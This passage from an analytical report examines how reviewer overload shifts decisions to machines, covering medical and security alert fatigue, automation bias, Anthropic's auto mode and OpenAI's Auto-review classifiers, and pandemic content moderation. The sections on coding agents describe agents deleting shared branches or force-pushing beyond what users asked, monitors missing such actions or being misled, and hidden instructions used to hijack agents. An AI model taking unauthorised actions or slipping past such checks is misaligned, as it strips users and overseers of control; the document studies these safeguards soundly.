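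|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, intensive care | About 90% | 84% | 14% |
| Interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 19% |
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% |

The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of reviewed overrides that were inappropriate, so it assumes that the reviewed cases were typical. Intensive care had the highest override rate but the smallest share of inappropriate overrides. Judged by override rate alone, intensive care would have seemed the most worrying of the three, even though it was working best.

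Security teams also ignore many alerts for good reason. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners for *99% False Positives*, and 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. Interviews with 21 practitioners then showed that most of these "false positives" are what analysts call benign triggers. The alarm has correctly detected something, such as an outdated program, that the organisation already knows about and has a legitimate reason to leave alone.

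In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the volume of security alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. From 2018 to 2022, the centre's network monitor produced 115 million alerts, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. If all nine people had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each alert. Of the alerts, 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and only 0.01% had any connection to a successful attack. Even reading every alert would not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

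An analyst who dismisses alerts quickly may still be judging them correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), a field study of 12 people, security staff judged 83% of real alarms correctly but rarely justified their judgments correctly. A poor written explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

But a habit of ignoring alerts can do serious harm when one of them is real. In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Target's detection tool raised an alarm, which its security team in Bangalore passed on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't trust their tools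 to act automatically. Here, too many alerts seem to have made people less willing to give a machine autonomy, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of reviewers expanded it.

### What happened when hospitals removed or ranked alerts

Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after one children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The acceptance rate doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this doesn't prove that the pharmacists paid more attention. If pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 of the remaining 50, or 14%, without changing their behaviour.

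A trial in intensive care units gives better evidence, since it measured what patients received. Showing doctors fewer alerts made the checking more effective. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, planned it as a stepped-wedge trial, in which units switch to the new system one after another in random order. After the switch, doctors saw only alerts about highly relevant interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations administered fell by 12 to 14%, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

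Narrow alerts have worked elsewhere too. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* reports that when pharmacists received alerts about just eight dangerous drug pairs, they dispensed those pairs 31% less often, down from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions. This was a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the intensive-care trial.

If managers don't reduce an excessive number of alerts, staff may do so themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes nurses ignoring alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and wards where staff deliberately switched alarms off. This resembles the undeclared change described in the claim about reviewer shortages, because the monitoring policy stays in force while ward staff stop following it.

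### Deferring to a machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested for it in 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

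Doctors who received error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed suggestions were worse than no suggestions.

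In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned only 23 right ones.

The sources seem to have made a large difference when the model was wrong. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and doctors the model had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the pattern fits earlier findings, collected by Mitchell and colleagues, that people take citations and fluent writing as signs of accuracy. An agent's tidy summary of its own work could mislead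 a code reviewer in the same way.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people defer more to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice, and in 38 of them (about 7%) they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The effort of correcting the AI may matter more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

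Doctors do not always defer to AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no discernible difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who had not. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison wasn't designed to test what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

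### Why better agents are harder to check

As agents make fewer errors, their long runs of good work give people a reason to trust the next piece. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that built up this trust on purpose. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

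*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who each completed six programming tasks while overseeing a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its checks in another two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the remaining two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

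Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This result needs replicating, because the lower figure comes from only six people and, overall, participants caught no more hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. If it holds, a single success is enough to make people less careful, and a good agent may produce hundreds in a row. Feedback may help, as it did in Mackworth's experiments. The share of hidden defects participants caught rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

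A better agent can let fewer faults through overall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 500 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of the faults, as in Wolfe's experiment, 35 faults get through. If only ten of the 1,000 are faulty and reviewers miss 30%, three get through. The number of changes would have to grow almost twelvefold before as many faults got through as before. Daily merges at Anthropic grew about that much between May and September 2026, but few teams will see faults become 50 times rarer over the same period.

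The return on reviewing changes more. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 250 hours. In that time, reviewers stop 465 faults with the worse agent, or one for every 32 minutes of work, but only seven with the better one, or one for every 36 hours. A manager who sees a reviewer go most of a working week without finding anything may reasonably ask whether the review is worth paying for, even if one of those seven faults would have deleted the customer database.

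## Why did coding agents stop asking for permission?

Developers reviewing permission prompts have to spot the rare dangerous command among dozens or hundreds of harmless ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relied on these prompts when it launched, but users approved almost all of them, and many found ways to stop them appearing. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In this mode, a second AI model judges the agent's actions in the user's place. OpenAI had released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as asking users, because it stops more dangerous commands than they do. The evidence for this is strong for users who approve prompts out of habit, but much weaker for users who read them.

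### How users got rid of the prompts

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running a command. A few harmless commands, such as `echo` (which prints text), were exempt, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that within weeks, users were paying less attention to what they approved. The company's first remedy was a sandbox, an enclosed area where the agent can change the project's files but can't use the network unless the user allows it. Claude Code rarely needs to ask about work inside the sandbox, and permission prompts fell by 84%. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and many tasks need the network.

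Users were approving 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the people still seeing prompts may have been a different group.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's machine reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, a larger share than Claude Code's users approve.

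Users' settings are better evidence that people had stopped reviewing. Anthropic published these figures for June 2026:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Command-line users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who had switched prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

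A shell command is a typed instruction to run a program. Some allow-rules cover only a narrow set of commands, such as those that run a project's tests. But 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule gives the agent nearly as much freedom, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are shares of all command-line users or only of those with a rule. The share of all users who had given the agent nearly unrestricted freedom was 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

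OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python`, and one settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

These rules are a good example of undeclared autonomy. An employer's policy may require developers to approve what their agents run, and that policy can stay in force for months after a developer has written a rule that makes it meaningless. The developer may have decided only that they never wanted to see that prompt again. The figures don't show how many users had employers with such a policy, or how many trusted the agent.

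### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, first for Team plan customers and soon afterwards for larger organisations (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Team plan and paid individual plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to turn it on.

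In late September, Anthropic extended the default to sessions that run through outside providers, according to its change log. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the default now covers terminal sessions on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another mode, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with permission prompts. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week for individual subscribers and teams.

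Anthropic announced the change in advance, gave its reasons and named the people who wrote them up, which counts against the claim that autonomy grows without anyone declaring it. But if a customer team's administrator had never set a mode, the team's agents went from asking for permission to mostly not asking, without anyone on the team having to decide. Each user saw a notice. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt offering to switch.

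### How auto mode decides

Auto mode puts each action through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies usually settles the matter:

1. **The user's rules.** Users can forbid a command, require a prompt for it or allow it. Auto mode keeps narrow allow-rules but suspends the broad ones, such as those for any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. **Exempt actions.** Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without a check, with a few exceptions. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can review these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
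3. **The classifier.** Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a separate AI model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can lift the block.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and can try a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the agent is running unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. Under the current rules, Claude Code only withholds the blocked action, and the agent keeps working.

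The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

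To make this judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and the tool output because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the name up or made it up.

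The default rules also affect the review of finished code. They stop the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. In March they treated pushing code directly to a project's main branch as bypassing review, but the current defaults allow it if the code passes the other checks. Many projects have their own protection against direct pushes. In a project without it, an agent in auto mode can now add code to the main branch without opening a pull request.

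### The error rates in March

Before the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It used one set, ordinary actions by its employees' agents, to measure how many the classifier wrongly blocked. It used the other two to measure how many dangerous actions the classifier missed.

| Test set | Sample | Error after the fast filter | Error after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
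| Real actions beyond what the user authorised, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less disruptive by cutting wrongly blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also lifts blocks that should have stayed. Anthropic could instead have shown the user everything the fast filter flagged, which would have let a person decide the doubtful cases. But hundreds of those commands would have been harmless, and users would probably have gone back to approving them without reading.

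Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real agents that went too far while trying to help. That is about nine misses in 52 cases, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those.

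In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

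In March, Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched permission prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic had evidence about how well ordinary permission prompts work. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

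The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
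| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that auto mode classified as harmless seem to have looked harmless to the testers too. Adding one of these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

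Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline resembles the fading attention that Mackworth measured. It might also reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all of them had kept catching 17%, as they did early on, they would have caught about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Shorter sessions or more testers would not have made this form of review work. Most testers probably treated the prompts as a formality from the start, perhaps because they had picked up the habit in their own work.

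### Why people refuse plans but not commands

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a task. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to run a single command, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

That is likely, because a plan is easier to judge than a single command. The user sees the plan before the work starts, and it describes something they care about in ordinary language. A command comes up in the middle of the work, and its effects may be hard to work out from its text. Refusing a plan is also more useful, because the option to refuse is labelled as a choice to keep planning and lets the user tell the agent what to change.

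For the same reason, the 39% is not a catch rate. Many of these users probably rejected a harmless plan because they wanted a different design, and plans may need changing more often than commands do. A good plan also can't guarantee safe actions. The agent that deleted shared branches might have presented a plan to "remove old branches", and the user might have approved it. The contrast suggests that people will exercise judgement if they get fewer and better questions, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step inside a reasonable plan.

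### How far the trial supports auto mode

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if users let its agents run for longer. The trial also used clearly dangerous commands, which should be relatively easy for a classifier designed to block such commands. The classifier missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the subtler real cases in March. Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the trial. Without that figure, the catch rates do not show how useful either was, because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command.

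The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command put nothing of theirs at risk, and they had less background knowledge to help them recognise one. A developer who knows which database holds the customer records might well have been more careful. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. Developers working on their own projects probably catch more than 13.6%, but they would need to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match auto mode. Ownership alone seems unlikely to make that much difference, given how many developers have switched the prompts off.

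A larger gap in the evidence is that the trial had no group assigned to review carefully. Anthropic could have told a second group to look for dangerous commands, or shown it only a handful of prompts with an explanation of each. The trial compares auto mode with the habitual clicking it replaced, and auto mode clearly did better. It can't show that auto mode is better than a person with the time and knowledge to review properly, or that replacing the reviewer was a better remedy than asking fewer questions. Intensive-care doctors gave fewer dangerous drug combinations once their software showed them only the alerts that mattered, and a similar change might help developers.

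Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

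Unlike the trial, these sessions involved real work, but users had chosen their own mode. If they saved manual approval for their riskiest work, manual approval would look worse than it is. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage.

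### Anthropic's advice for high-stakes work

When Anthropic announced the new default, it still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers or staff depend on. In its documentation, it also warns against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four auto mode sessions at once and checks on them occasionally. When the work affects other teams, he reviews each item before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands in their settings.

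The advice is harder to follow when a task doesn't look dangerous at the start. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up old branches has no reason to consider it a high-stakes change, and it becomes one only if the agent goes too far. Users can reduce this risk with a standing rule that requires a prompt for particular commands, such as any push to a shared server, and keep auto mode for the rest.

Users may also follow the advice but still approve commands without reading them carefully, since switching to manual approval doesn't make anyone read more carefully. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in that mode. Manual approval should work better for someone who switches to it rarely and for a reason, but Anthropic's studies did not test this.

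### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox. By default, it can edit files and run commands in an approved folder without asking, but it must request permission to go further. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second AI agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

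The agent's autonomy has grown, because no person approved those 713 actions. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". The sandbox and its limits stay the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

The two companies give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and tool output, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up. It should therefore be better at working out where a detail came from, but it is also more exposed to persuasion by the agent and to hostile text in a file. OpenAI also stops the agent sooner, ending its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

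In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Its miss rate of about 10% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. OpenAI also tested Auto-review on requests that its own staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. That is good evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that people would approve. The test didn't measure whether the staff were right to approve those requests, and OpenAI didn't publish a trial like Anthropic's to show what its users would have caught.

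OpenAI acknowledges that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and that the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. For its own engineers, OpenAI combines Auto-review with a mandatory sandbox and a list of permitted network destinations, according to *Running Codex safely*.

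Independent evidence about either system is still limited. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to do. Auto mode missed a far larger share of unauthorised actions than in Anthropic's own tests, partly because some of them were file edits, which never reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder tasks and do not see it as contradicting Anthropic's figures. But unclear instructions are common in practice, so the share missed in real use could be higher than 17%.

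An outside firm that Anthropic commissioned tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. None of its attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Almost none succeeded against the same models with permission checks off either, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. The software developer Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation.

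### Where the checking went

Without permission prompts, people mostly see an agent's work after it is finished. Anthropic reports that agents at Adobe and Nuro run in auto mode and give engineers completed pull requests to review, in Nuro's case after working overnight. This may be a better use of engineers' attention, since a finished change is easier to understand than a stream of separate commands. But reviewing the code can't undo a deletion or leak that happened while the agent was working, and may not reveal it.

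The change also adds to code reviewers' workload. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests. Keener users may have adopted it first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. To the extent that it did, developers are using the time they save on prompts to produce more code for others to review, and at many companies reviewers were already behind.

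## What did content platforms do when they ran short of moderators?

In March 2020 YouTube and Facebook sent many of their content moderators home because of the pandemic, not because software had become good enough to replace them. This makes the effect of the shortage easier to isolate than with coding agents, which improved while reviewers were falling behind, so that either change could have led people to check less. YouTube let its software remove videos that a person would normally have checked first, then brought moderators back within months. Facebook acted on more posts of some kinds and far fewer of others. In 2026 Facebook's parent company, Meta, began replacing moderators with language models. A shortage is a much weaker explanation for this change, because Meta was cutting the moderators itself.

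Most moderation software is simpler than an AI agent because it judges one post at a time. But the autonomy of both depends on whether their decisions take effect before a person reviews them.

### Wrongful removals or missed violations

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software sent videos that might break the rules to human reviewers. Every quarter the reviewers found that millions of these videos broke no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers during the pandemic, YouTube could either remove only what they had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos by itself, which would take down more harmless ones.

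Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos, of which 600 break the rules, and reviewers always judge correctly. With enough reviewers, the platform removes the 600 and keeps the other 400. If reviewers have time for only 300, picked at random, they remove 180 and leave 420 violations online. If the platform removes everything the software flags, it misses none of the 600 but wrongly removes 400. It can also take a middle course, such as removing only the videos the software rates most likely to break the rules. But with the same software and the same few reviewers, it can't leave fewer violations online without wrongly removing more videos.

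Platforms can't avoid the problem by letting flagged videos wait for a moderator, because the videos are often already public and people can watch them while they're in the queue. Waiting can work in code review, where a pull request does nothing until someone merges it.

### YouTube let its software remove more

YouTube chose to remove more videos. In the two areas it considered most sensitive, violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. The table combines removal figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) with appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). The percentages are calculated from these figures.

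| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Uploaders appealed against about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. For the extra removals, the success rate was probably even higher than the overall 50%. Appeals rose by 159,000 from the previous quarter, and reinstatements rose by 120,000. If the usual removals led to as many appeals and reinstatements as before, about 75% of the additional appeals succeeded.

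To limit the damage, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. It also put extra staff on appeals. People therefore still checked some of the software's decisions, but only after the uploader appealed.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of errors

If the reviewers judged the appeals correctly, at least about 161,000 removals (1.4%) were wrong. The true number could be almost anywhere between that and 5.7 million, which is the result of applying the 50% rate to every removal. The higher figure is almost certainly far too high, because someone who has lost a harmless video has more reason to appeal than a spammer who knew the rules, and 3.2 million of the removed videos were spam, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*.

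Comparing the two quarters is safer, because they share much of the bias. Even so, the pandemic rules may have changed who appealed. An uploader who faced no strike had less to gain from an appeal, so some wrongful removals may have gone unchallenged. But YouTube had warned uploaders to expect more removals, which may have encouraged them to appeal. Some appeals also concerned videos removed in the previous quarter, since uploaders have 30 days to appeal, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains.

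Appeals also reveal only wrongful removals. Nobody appeals when a harmful video stays online, so a platform that responded to a shortage by removing less content would probably receive fewer appeals and might look more accurate.

### The moderators came back

In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said the company was bringing back more human reviewers (Tubefilter, *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, 2020). He said machines had been less precise than people, and that human judgement mattered most for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Two years later, YouTube removed 5.6 million videos in a quarter, according to Google (2022), which is close to the number before the pandemic, though uploads and rules had changed since.

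This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of reviewers can expand a machine's autonomy. The reviewers became unavailable for a reason unrelated to the software, the software then made more decisions alone, and YouTube said the shortage was why. YouTube also sought to restore human review once it could, which it would have had little reason to do if it simply trusted its software. However, YouTube was open about the change, announcing it in March 2020 and later describing the choice it had made. A sudden, visible shortage may be easier to acknowledge than one that builds up over several years.

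### Facebook did less where it depended on people

Tubefilter contrasted YouTube with Facebook, which it thought had preferred to remove less content. The figures in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) are more mixed. They count the posts the company acted on, for example by removing them or covering them with a warning.

| Type of content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
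|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
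| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |

Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation. Reviewers' decisions also improved the software that found copies of those posts, so losing reviewers probably reduced what the software could find. Rosen says that the remaining reviewers dealt with the most harmful posts first.

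The increases are weaker evidence of the shortage's effects. Around the same time, Facebook improved its software for detecting hate speech in English and extended it in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, so it might have acted on more posts even with a full staff. Some of the decreases may also have started before the shortage. Facebook acted on 5 million posts with suicide content in late 2019 and 1.7 million in early 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), but the reviewers went home only near the end of that period. Instagram's decrease is stronger evidence because its numbers had been rising until then.

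Facebook estimates people's exposure to harmful posts by measuring prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. A fall in the number of posts it acts on doesn't show how many harmful posts people saw. But that quarter, Facebook gave removing content priority over measuring it, and couldn't calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence. For suicide content, it reported only that prevalence was below 0.05%, which would have been true even if prevalence had quadrupled from 0.01% to 0.04%. The shortage therefore weakened both the checking of content and the measurements that could have shown how weaker checking affected users.

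### When a backlog leaves no trace

Facebook also stopped offering appeals in many cases. Users could still say they disagreed, and Rosen says the company reviewed many of these complaints. But Instagram recorded no appeals and Facebook very few, according to the digital rights group EFF. Instagram had restored 16,200 posts in the first quarter after appeals against removals for child nudity or exploitation, but it restored ten in the second quarter.

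It is very unlikely that Instagram had almost stopped making mistakes. At the error rate revealed by first-quarter appeals, about 7,800 of its second-quarter removals would have been wrong. There are signs that mistakes became more common on Facebook. Without formal appeals, the company restored 533,000 posts it had classed as terrorist content, about 6% of the total, compared with about 3% in the previous quarter.

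Facebook limited the number of cases reaching its reviewers by turning appeals away. Unlike turning away pull requests, this gives the software more autonomy, because its removals become final. It also keeps the queue short, so the average wait for the remaining appeals may look acceptable.

An appeal can also go unreviewed. Meta once removed a post in Urdu that reported the Taliban's reopening of schools for women and girls. The user's appeal went to a special queue, where nobody reviewed it, according to a 2022 report by The Verge. Facebook had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers assigned to that queue. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, later found that the removal was wrong. We can't tell from one case how often this happened, but a platform with thousands of moderators can still have very few who read a particular language.

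The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and the median time they take to decide complaints. These figures are useful, but they don't always reveal a backlog. The requirement to count moderators by language doesn't cover Urdu, which is not an official EU language, and a headcount doesn't show whether there are enough moderators unless the number of posts each must review is also known. A platform that decides 60% of complaints within an hour can also report a median of under an hour while leaving the rest for months.

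### Meta replaces contractors with language models

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. These contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said the change would take several years and promised to put each AI system in charge only after that system had consistently beaten existing methods in every test. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. EU law separately prevents platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means.

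By June, language models were already handling half of the requests at Meta that would have gone to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The share of moderators replaced may differ. For some types of content, Meta aimed to exceed 90% of requests by the end of 2026, a target also reported in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

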